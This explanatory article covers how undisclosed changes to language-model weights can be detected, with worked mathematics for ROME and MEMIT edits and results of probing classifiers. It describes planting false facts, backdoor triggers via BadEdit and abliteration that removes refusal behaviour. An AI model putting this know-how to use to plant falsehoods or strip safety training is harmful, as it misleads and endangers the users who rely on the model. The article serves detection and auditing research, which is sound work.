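# Detecting tampering in language models from hidden states and output probabilities

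## What is tampering with a language model, and what can a detector measure?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Tampering is any change to a released model's weights that nobody has disclosed to its user, whatever the motive. Someone might tamper with a model to make it answer one question falsely, lose its knowledge of a whole subject, stop refusing harmful requests or react to a secret phrase. The altered copy can behave like the original on nearly everything else.

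Many developers publish their models' weights for download, often through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can also upload a modified copy. In *PoisonGPT*, Mithril Security describes altering GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The company then uploaded the altered model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real name. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that the model was for research only but did not mention the planted falsehood. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that such platforms do not check whether a re-shared model was produced by the training its uploader describes.

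### From a prompt to probabilities

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token *i* at layer *l* as

h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

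Here *a* is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m* is that of a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to the vector *h*, which is called the hidden state or activation. Each position can use information only from its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token, "of", has access to the whole prompt.

After the final layer the model rescales the hidden state at "of" and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product with the row for "Paris" is a single number, the logit of "Paris". The softmax function turns all the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

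p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 8 for "Paris", 5 for "Lyon" and 4 for "Rome". Their output probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Applying the same final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, gives a rough picture of how the answer forms. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran it on almost the same sentence in Ministral-3-8B. At the last token, the top-ranked entry is noise for most of the first half of the network, then "city" from layer 19 to layer 24, and "Paris" from layer 25 to the end, except at one layer near the top, where it is underscores. Such pictures should be read cautiously because some versions of the lens first learn a correction from a body of text, and the choice of text can change the result. He and colleagues found that, at one layer, a lens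 fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text disagreed about the top token for every prompt, although the hidden states were identical.

Changing a language model's weights changes how it processes a given prompt. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and "Rome" became the most probable next token. A detector needs some difference between the numbers the model computes when it gives this edited answer and those it computes when it gives an answer learned in ordinary training. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which introduced the task of detecting edited facts, looks for that difference in the last token's hidden state at the last layer and in the 1,000 largest next-token probabilities.

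### Kinds of alteration

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to one factual question and leaves the rest as it was. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Eiffel Tower, located in city, Paris), and an edit replaces the object. Locate-and-edit methods compute a direct change to chosen middle-layer weights. ROME, introduced by Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single matrix in one layer. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. Hypernetwork methods such as MEND and MALMEN train a second network that produces the weight change. The next section gives the mathematics. Editing takes little time. For ten facts in LLAMA-7B, Youssef and colleagues cite timings of under 7 seconds with MEND, once its second network exists, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. Other editing methods keep new facts in an add-on module and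 leave the weights unchanged. Removing the module undoes the edits, so these methods fall outside tampering as defined above.

Unlearning trains a model to lose a body of knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping its other abilities. A developer may do this openly, for example to remove private data. It becomes tampering when users are given the model as if nothing had been removed. A detector then has to find a subject on which the model does worse than it should, rather than a single false answer.

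Removing safety training is meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Further training on data without refusals can gradually weaken this behavior. Abliteration is a more targeted method that finds the direction in hidden-state space associated with refusal and alters the weights so that this direction no longer has its effect. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that counted 8,608 safety-modified repositories on Hugging Face. The modified models complied with unsafe requests 74–80% of the time, compared with 19% for the originals. Many such models have names that disclose the change ("abliterated", "uncensored"), but the name no longer helps identify them if someone removes the label.

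A planted trigger, or backdoor, makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choosing when certain tokens appear in the input. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications, where an applicant who knows the trigger is always approved. They also describe BadEdit, which plants a trigger by knowledge editing and needs as few as 15 poisoned samples and about two minutes of computing. Other researchers have used the editing method ROME to break safety training by inserting an unethical response. Identifying the technique therefore does not reveal the attacker's purpose, and a detector that recognises one technique may catch several kinds of harm, or miss the same harm done with a different technique.

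### Three different questions

*Has this Fact been Edited?* addresses fact-level detection, which tests whether a given answer comes from an edit. The auditor must already have a list of facts to check, and finding no edits in a thousand of them does not show that any other fact is unedited.

Model-level detection aims to determine whether anyone has altered a model at all. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves this to future work, while Youssef and colleagues consider it the more useful goal, since checking facts means monitoring every output indefinitely. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) makes a start with a network that takes only another model's weights as input and predicts whether fine-tuning has changed them, and which ones. Its tests use small models in controlled settings as stand-ins for the real problem.

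One can also ask what kind of alteration was made. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, argue that the label "edited" alone is a poor basis for deciding how to respond, because correcting an outdated fact and planting a lie both count as edits. They trained classifiers to sort answers into unedited knowledge, ordinary fact updates and several harmful types of edit (misinformation, bias, offensive content and misleading behaviour). The classifiers' average F1 score, a measure explained below, was 0.745 over 92 experiments, and the researchers say the remaining errors still pose a significant risk.

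### What the auditor has access to

How far any of these questions can be answered depends on what the auditor can get at.

| Access | What the auditor can measure | A typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with a clean reference | Weights, hidden states and probabilities of both copies | Compare the two copies directly |
| Weights, no clean reference | Hidden states and probabilities of the suspect copy | Apply a classifier trained on known alterations elsewhere |
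| Output probabilities only | Next-token probabilities, often just the largest few | Look for unusual confidence, or for change over time |
| Text only | Sampled answers | Compare answers with outside knowledge |

The levels overlap, since an auditor who sees only text can estimate the probabilities behind an answer by sampling it enough times. But hidden states can reveal tampering that does not yet show in text. Parekh (2026) reports in *CANARY* that harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data appeared in generated text only when more than 7.5% of the examples were poisoned, but could be detected from hidden states at 1%.

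If the auditor has the exact original, checking whether anything changed is almost trivial, as Li and colleagues remark. The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for nonzero values. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from every bit of a file, does the same job without a second copy. If the developer has published the original's hash, the hash of an altered file will not match it. Either check against EleutherAI's own release would have exposed the altered GPT-J-6B. Neither would have found the sentence about Gagarin, because a difference in the weights shows where the model was changed but not what it now gets wrong.

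The check stops being useful once there is an innocent reason for the files to differ. Messenger lists two such reasons, conversion to another file format and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Format conversion may change the hash without changing any weights, while quantization slightly changes nearly every weight. An auditor who knows exactly how the file was converted or quantized can repeat the process on the clean original and compare the results, but downloads do not always include that information.

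Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, is the harder case because it is meant to change the weights. Youssef and colleagues imagine a model that someone has fine-tuned to summarise news and that also contains a few political falsehoods. The model differs from the original, as its uploader says it should, and it does summarise better. The difference between the two sets of weights is the sum of the honest and dishonest changes, and subtracting one set from the other can't separate them. A clean reference is still useful because the auditor can run both models on the same prompts and compare their hidden states. But the auditor also needs a standard for how much change, and what kind, honest fine-tuning produces.

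### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier is a small statistical model that predicts a label from hidden states. To build one that detects edited facts, an auditor needs a model in which some edits are known. If the edits to the suspect model are unknown, the auditor can edit another copy of the same base model and use that for training. The auditor prompts the model for edited and unedited facts, records the hidden state at the last token, labels each state as edited or unedited, and fits the classifier to the labeled states. The auditor then tests the classifier on facts left out of the training set.

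The classifier can be simple. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, s = w·h + b, and converts it to a probability of "edited" by 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Fitting chooses *w* and *b* so that edited examples score high and unedited ones score low, which means finding a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the two groups. AdaBoost, the classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, combines many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. Both classifiers work equally well with output probabilities.

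A good score shows that the input differs between the two groups, but not that the edit causes the difference. If all the edited facts in the training set were about cities and all the unedited ones about people, a classifier could score perfectly by telling cities from people. *Has this Fact been Edited?* controlled for this by training the same classifier on the same two sets of facts, but with hidden states taken from the model before editing. That classifier did no better than chance, so the choice of facts does not explain the scores after editing.

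### Reading the scores

Suppose a test set holds 100 edited answers and 100 unedited ones, and a classifier produces the following (invented) results.

| | Flagged as edited | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actually edited | 80 | 20 |
| Actually unedited | 10 | 90 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are edits: 80 of 90, or 88.9%. Recall is the share of edits that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of unedited answers flagged by mistake, here 10%, and accuracy is the share of all answers classified correctly, 170 of 200, or 85%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in their harmonic mean,

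F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which gives 84.2%. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs, so neither can be very poor if F1 is high.

A classifier that flags every answer without examining it still gets an F1 of 66.7% on a balanced set, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50% (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5). Flagging at random half the time gives 50%. An F1 in the sixties on a balanced set may therefore mean very little, and 66.7% is a useful baseline for judging such scores.

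Some detectors that score below this baseline still carry information. For MALMEN, a hypernetwork method, *Has this Fact been Edited?* reports an F1, precision and recall of 62.0% for GPT-J on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. If the test set was balanced, as the control's precision of about 50% suggests, accuracy was also 62%, which is better than guessing. The same paper's probability-based classifier for MEND has a higher F1 of 76.5%, with a recall of 96.1% but a precision of only 63.5%. On a balanced set, those numbers imply that it flagged about 55% of the unedited facts. Precision also depends on how common edits are, so it would be much lower in a model where nearly every answer is genuine.

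## How does editing a fact change hidden states and output probabilities?

Editing methods vary in how much the hidden states and output probabilities behind an edited answer differ from those behind an ordinary one. ROME is the easiest method to follow because a single formula describes its entire change to the model.

### A feed-forward layer as a store of facts

ROME changes a feed-forward network, the part of a layer that adds the term *m* to the hidden state. The first of the network's two matrices, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's hidden state into a vector *k*. The second, *W*, multiplies *k* to give m = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory. The vector *k* is a key that stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and *Wk* is the value stored under that key, which carries properties of the tower such as its city. If the columns of a matrix *K* are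 all the stored keys and the columns of *V* are their values, training has in effect set *W* so that *WK* is as close as possible to *V*.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, completes correctly. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and then restored parts of the noise-free computation. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues infer that middle layers retrieve the subject's properties while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

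### ROME's update

To plant a fact, ROME takes one middle layer and replaces *W* with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k\** is the key for the subject. ROME averages the keys it gets at the subject's last token when different random words come before the name.
- *v\** is the new value, a vector that makes the model give the planted answer.
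- *C* = KKᵀ records which directions the stored keys use most. Nobody has a list of those keys, so ROME estimates *C*, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

The formula gives the Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close to *V* as possible, in the least-squares sense, while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. The old matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ, so subtracting leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update.

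In this invented example, each key and value has two numbers. The first number of a value is the logit of "Paris" and the second is the logit of "Rome". The example leaves out the rest of the network. *W* is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The memory holds four copies of the key (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower's key is k\* = (2, 1), so its old value is also (2, 1). The logit of "Paris" is therefore 1 higher than that of "Rome", which gives "Paris" a probability of 73.1%. The attacker wants to change the value to v\* = (0, 3).

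1. C⁻¹k\* = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).
2. The product with k\* is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.
3. Λ = ((0, 3) − (2, 1)) / 2 = (−1, 1).
4. The update Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ has the rows (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1).
5. The new matrix Ŵ has the rows (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 2).

Multiplying Ŵ by (2, 1) gives (0, 3), as intended, and "Rome" now has a probability of 95.3%. The edit also changes the outputs for other keys. The rare key (0, 1) used to return (0, 1) and now returns (−1, 2). The output for the common key (1, 0) moves half as far, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the two cities tied. Without the protection of *C* (with the identity matrix in its place), the common key would have returned (0.2, 0.8) and its answer would have flipped to Rome. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so two subjects usually interfere with each other much less than they must in two dimensions.

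Both rows of the update are multiples of the same row, (0.5, 1), which makes the update a rank-one matrix. ROME's changes always have this form. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern in the weights to identify the layer that ROME edited.

### Why the planted answer becomes so probable

ROME finds v\* by gradient descent, without changing any of the model's weights. The loss has two parts. The first is −log p, where *p* is the probability of the planted answer, averaged over several random prefixes. The second measures how much the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" differ from those of the unaltered model, so that the model still treats the tower as a tower. The search ends when the loss reaches 0.05, or after 20 steps.

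That stopping rule matters for detection because it requires a higher probability than ordinary training usually gives a correct answer. The second part of the loss cannot be negative, so a total of 0.05 means that −log p averages 0.05 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% or more. In the example, the value (0, 3) gives a probability just above 95%, whereas a lead of 1 for "Rome" would have been enough to match the probability the model formerly gave "Paris". Ordinary training has no comparable target for a single fact. It spreads probability over all the words that might plausibly follow a phrase, and even for facts GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the probability of the right answer averaged only 27.0%.

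Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the planted and original answers on CounterFact. Before editing, the original answer was more probable by an average of 4.8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 7.2 in GPT-J. After a ROME edit, the planted answer was more probable by 97.9 and 99.4 points on the same prompts. An auditor is unlikely to know the exact wording the attacker used, but the planted answer's lead was still far from normal on reworded prompts, at 62.7 and 74.1 points.

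Ordinary fine-tuning on the planted statement produced leads of 98.8 and 99.9 points, because it ran until the loss reached 0.03. High confidence therefore indicates that someone optimised the model hard for one answer, but not necessarily with ROME.

### How MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN differ

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that ROME performed well up to 10 CounterFact edits but was deteriorating by 32. The paper introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a change to the hidden state, at the highest layer it will edit, that makes the new answer likely. It then spreads that change over several consecutive layers. In GPT-J, these are the six layers from 3 to 8, and the first supplies a sixth of the change. MEMIT then recomputes what is missing, and the next layer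 supplies a fifth of that. This continues until the last layer supplies whatever remains.

Within each layer the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, *R* holds the gaps between their intended and current values, and C₀ plays the role of *C*, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect old facts. ROME forces the new value to come out exactly. MEMIT minimises the total error on old and new facts together, so it may stop short. Applied to the two-number example in a single layer, with C₀ equal to *C*, this formula closes two thirds of the gap. The tower's value becomes (0.67, 2.33) and "Rome" gets 84%, where ROME's update gave 95%. Practical settings restrain MEMIT further. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists at most 25 optimisation steps for GPT-J and caps the change at 0.75 times the length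 of the original hidden state.

MEND starts from the gradient, the weight change that one step of ordinary training on the new fact would make. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector times a row vector. MEND uses a second network to transform these two vectors into a more effective weight change, usually in the last few layers. When such changes for many facts are added together, they can cancel one another. MALMEN instead solves a least-squares problem to find one combined change that fits the whole batch.

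MEND's edits also change answers about related subjects. Meng and colleagues tested subjects that shared the edited subject's original answer and should have kept it. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the planted one for 78.1% of these prompts. This fell to 75.4% after ROME edits and 37.9% after MEND edits. In one case, after MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. These unintended changes make detection harder because answers about unedited subjects begin to resemble edited ones.

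### What the edited models look like

*Has this Fact been Edited?* compared all four methods on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits in each setting and kept only those whose new answer ranked first for a reworded prompt, which favours edits with a strong effect.

Linear discriminant analysis finds the line along which two labelled groups of hidden states are furthest apart relative to their spread. When the last-layer states of edited and unedited facts were projected onto that line, the two groups overlapped in unaltered GPT-J. They separated clearly after ROME edits and less clearly after MEMIT edits. After MEND or MALMEN edits they still overlapped, and two other projection techniques did not separate them either. These projections show that MEND and MALMEN, the two hypernetwork methods, leave a much fainter trace at the last layer, though a more flexible classifier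 might still find a difference.

The researchers averaged the ten largest next-token probabilities for each fact and plotted the distribution of these averages. The paper places one peak near 0.3, but ten probabilities that sum to at most 1 cannot average more than 0.1, so only the direction of the shifts is reliable. In GPT-J on CounterFact, ROME and MEND raised the averages for edited facts most, followed by MEMIT and MALMEN. MEND also raised them for unedited facts, which fits the spillover that Meng and colleagues found. The distributions for edited and unedited facts were most similar with MALMEN.

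The comparison partly reflects how many facts the researchers edited at once. They made ROME and MEND edits one at a time but inserted 1,000 facts together with MEMIT and MALMEN. ROME and MEND, which raised probability the most, therefore never had to fit several facts into the same weights. A MEMIT edit of a single fact might look more like a ROME edit.

Few measurements exist for newer models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 facts to compare the average probability of the original answer before editing with that of the planted answer afterwards.

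| Model | Method | Original answer before editing | Planted answer after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 4.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.6% | 61.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | ROME | 0.0025% | 0.020% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | MEMIT | 0.0025% | 0.012% |

The GPT-2 XL rows agree with the older results. The starting figure is lower than 27.0% because Meng and colleagues had selected facts the model completed correctly. In LLaMA-3.2, a 2024 model from Meta, the probability rose about eightfold with ROME, from 0.0025% to 0.020%, and almost fivefold with MEMIT. It was still so low that the measured token is very unlikely to have been the model's top prediction. The size of the rise also varied widely between facts. With ROME, the average rise divided by its spread was 3.78 in GPT-2 XL and 0.34 in LLaMA-3.2. Holmov and colleagues regard the LLaMA-3.2 results as the same pattern at lower absolute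 values. But such a small rise is of little use to a detector that looks for unusually confident answers, and over-confidence remains well established only in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Where in the network the difference appears

An edit leaves the hidden states before the edited layer unchanged, so a classifier that reads them should do no better than chance. The edit mainly changes the layer's output at the subject's last token, but detectors take their readings at the end of the prompt. The effect usually reaches that position only after attention in a later layer carries it there.

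A layer-by-layer test in *Has this Fact been Edited?* matches this account. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each layer's hidden states, for ROME and MEMIT only. They used ROME to edit layer 7 of GPT-J and layer 19 of GPT-2 XL, and F1 began to rise at layers 7–8 in GPT-J and layer 19 in GPT-2 XL. They appear to count layers from one, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives ROME's default in GPT-J as layer 6, and Meng and colleagues, who count from zero, edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. With MEMIT, the scores also rose above chance at or shortly after the edited layers.

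In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the best scores came from layers 13 to 27 for ROME and layers 17 to 27 for MEMIT. The last layer scored slightly worse.

| Layer of GPT-J | F1 for ROME edits | F1 for MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|
| Second to last | 90% | 72% |
| Last | 85% | 67% |

The paper suggests that locate-and-edit methods may make the model's answer form in earlier layers than usual, which would explain why the difference is already strong in the middle layers. It does not establish why the signal weakens by the last layer. One possible reason is that the last hidden state mostly encodes the next word, which can be the same for edited and unedited facts. A detector that reads only the last layer loses about five points of F1 on these edits.

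Holmov and colleagues measured how much each component adds to the logit of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward network that ROME edited contributed 4.55 to the planted answer, 35 times the 0.13 it contributed to the original answer before editing. Attention in the following layers then added far more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention's contribution rose sharply much later, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced smaller changes at each edited layer, but they led to a similar surge in later attention. The best layer for detection may therefore be well above the edited one, and its distance from the edit may differ between models.

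### What remains of the original fact

ROME's formula replaces the value that one layer returns for one subject. Other layers may still hold the old fact, and Holmov and colleagues tested whether they could recover it. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix, where a zero deletes the weight. Training aimed to make the original answer more probable than the planted one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. They used the same mask for every edit, so it could not store a separate correction for each one.

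On facts absent from the mask's training, masking made the original answer more probable than the planted one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method, up from at most 7.2% before masking. In GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted 10% of the edited layer's weights and reversed 82% of ROME edits. On types of relation absent from its training, it still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. Even full recovery might not reach 100%, since unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer the higher probability in only about 78% of the CounterFact tests that Meng and colleagues ran on a different sample.

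A mask could also stop an edit from working by damaging the layer, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and deleting weights with the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, the mask slightly raised perplexity, from 9.6 to 10.1 after ROME edits and from 10.8 to 12.5 after MEMIT edits.

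These results support the researchers' view that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without erasing it. The mask removed the surge in later attention but left most feed-forward contributions near their original course. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on the weights the mask deletes. The old fact can also survive because ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that editing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. An auditor who knows which fact to suspect could look for such contradictions in the model's text alone.

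Different edits may leave similar traces in the hidden states if they depend on many of the same weights. Holmov and colleagues suggest that this is why a classifier trained on some edited facts can recognise others. They did not test a detector, and their experiments did not include MEND or MALMEN, whose edits are the hardest to distinguish in the hidden states.

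## How well do simple classifiers detect edited facts from a few examples?

Trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, a simple classifier can detect over 90% of ROME edits in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. It misses more MEMIT edits, and on MEND and MALMEN edits it sometimes does little better than guessing. These results come from *Has this Fact been Edited?* and are all in-domain, meaning the training and test facts come from the same edited model, dataset and editing method.

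### The experiment

The researchers applied the four methods to both models with facts from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, which gives 16 settings. One CounterFact edit makes Ramon Magsaysay a citizen of Sweden. zsRE consists of factual questions and answers, so an edit based on it looks more like a correction than a lie. One of its facts is that Andrea Guatelli played football as a goalkeeper.

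The researchers attempted 1,000 edits in each setting and kept those that worked on a reworded prompt. The number kept ranged from 127 for MALMEN in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact to 878 for MALMEN in GPT-J on zsRE. Half of 127 is about 63, so they used 63 edited and 63 unedited facts for training in every setting. The remaining edits and an equal number of unedited facts formed the test set, which had between 128 and 1,630 answers.

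The last-layer hidden state has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. With the 1,000 largest output probabilities added, the classifier had thousands of input features but only 126 training examples.

### One round of AdaBoost

Each round of AdaBoost adds one decision tree and then reweights the training examples. The formulas below follow Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, a review by one of the method's two inventors.

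This invented example has ten training answers, five edited and five unedited, and each starts with a weight of 0.1. The first tree labels an answer as edited if the largest next-token probability is above 60%. It classifies eight answers correctly. It misses one edited answer that the model gives with low confidence, and it wrongly flags one unedited answer that the model gives with high confidence.

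1. The weighted error is ε = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
2. The tree's vote counts for α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. A tree that did no better than chance would have an error of 0.5 and a vote of zero.
3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each correctly labelled answer by e^(−α) = 0.5, which gives 0.05, and that of each mislabelled answer by e^α = 2, which gives 0.2.
4. The weights now add up to 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 makes them sum to one again, at 0.0625 for each correct answer and 0.25 for each mistake.

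The two misclassified answers now carry half of the total weight, so the first tree would score no better than chance if AdaBoost used it again. The next tree has to use a feature that classifies those two answers better. After the last round, each tree votes +1 for edited or −1 for unedited. AdaBoost multiplies each vote by the tree's α and adds the results, and the sign of the sum determines the label.

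Training errors can disappear quickly this way. Schapire shows that the share of mislabelled training examples is at most the product of the totals from step 4. If every tree had a weighted error of 0.2, the limit after 11 rounds would be 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%. With ten examples, a single error would be 10%, so there would be none. But some of those trees may rely on features that separate the training answers only by chance, and those trees won't help with new facts.

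### Results by editing method

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on the test facts for a classifier given both kinds of feature and for classifiers given only one.

| Method | Model | Dataset | Both | Hidden states | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | zsRE | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| ROME | GPT-J | CounterFact | 90.7 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 96.6 | 96.1 | 92.3 |
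| ROME | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 92.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | zsRE | 88.7 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | CounterFact | 77.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 74.2 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 74.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | zsRE | 81.4 | 60.4 | 81.9 |
| MEND | GPT-J | CounterFact | 59.4 | 59.4 | 76.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 72.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 |
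| MEND | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 53.6 | 52.5 | 73.0 |
| MALMEN | GPT-J | zsRE | 76.0 | 49.7 | 74.0 |
| MALMEN | GPT-J | CounterFact | 62.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 70.4 | 48.5 | 68.0 |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 67.7 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

The best F1 score was 98.0%, for ROME in GPT-J on zsRE. The classifier caught about 792 of 813 edits and wrongly flagged about 11 of 813 unedited facts. When the same features were taken from the models before editing, F1 was between 46.2% and 49.8%, so for ROME the classifier is clearly detecting an effect of the edits.

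The researchers suggest that ROME and MEMIT edits are easier to detect because these methods raise the probability of only the edited facts, whereas the hypernetwork methods mostly change the last few layers and affect edited and unedited facts more similarly. The number of simultaneous edits, which differed between methods, probably also affects detection.

Small differences in the table may be noise. For MALMEN edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the test set had only 64 edited facts. The reported precision and recall imply that the classifier using both kinds of feature and the one using probabilities alone each caught 43 of them. Their scores of 67.7% and 65.6% differ only because one raised 20 false alarms and the other 24.

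### Hidden states or probabilities?

Classifiers that use only hidden states detect ROME edits well and MEMIT edits fairly well, but their F1 scores for MEND and MALMEN edits are between 48.5% and 62.6%. The choice of classifier could partly explain these lower scores, because the researchers tried logistic regression on hidden states only for ROME and MEMIT edits. It made little difference for those edits. On the last layer of GPT-J with CounterFact facts, the two classifiers' scores were within two points of each other.

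Probabilities alone are more dependable, with F1 never below 65.2%. They gave the best result in all four MEND settings and in two others, while the combination was best in the remaining ten.

The largest gap is for MEND in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where probabilities alone reach an F1 of 73.0% and the combination only 53.6%. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 66.7%. The probability-based classifier had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 91.5%. It caught about 634 of 693 edits but also flagged about 411 of 693 unedited facts, for an accuracy of 66%. The probability-based classifier for MALMEN in GPT-J on CounterFact also had an accuracy of 66%, but its F1 was only 65.2% because it flagged fewer edited and unedited facts. The MEND classifier is therefore better than guessing, but much of its F1 comes from flagging so many answers.

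Adding hidden states lowered accuracy in that MEND setting from 66% to 55%. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves the reason to future work, but a plausible one is the number of features. Suppose that 1,600 features carried no information, were independent of each other, and each split the 126 training answers at its median. A typical feature would label 63 answers correctly, give or take about six, but the best of the 1,600 would label about 82 correctly, or 65%, by chance. The probabilities are about that accurate for MEND edits, so a tree could easily pick an uninformative hidden-state feature over a useful probability. This calculation is only a rough guide because real hidden-state features are correlated.

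The results for MEND in GPT-J on CounterFact fit this explanation. The classifier trained on both hidden states and probabilities had exactly the same precision, recall and F1 as the one trained on hidden states alone, which suggests that its trees never used a probability. An auditor with few examples might do better to train a separate classifier on each kind of feature, or to reduce the hidden state's dimension before combining it with the probabilities.

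### How many examples are enough

The researchers also varied the training set size, using only output probabilities. The next table gives accuracy instead of F1, which is misleading in several of these cases.

| Edits | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J, zsRE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, zsRE | 84.6% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| MEND, GPT-J, zsRE | 72.1% | 83.2% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
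| ROME, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 63.6% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 51.2% | 71.9% | 67.9% | 72.2% |
| MALMEN, GPT-J, CounterFact | 51.3% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 50.1% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

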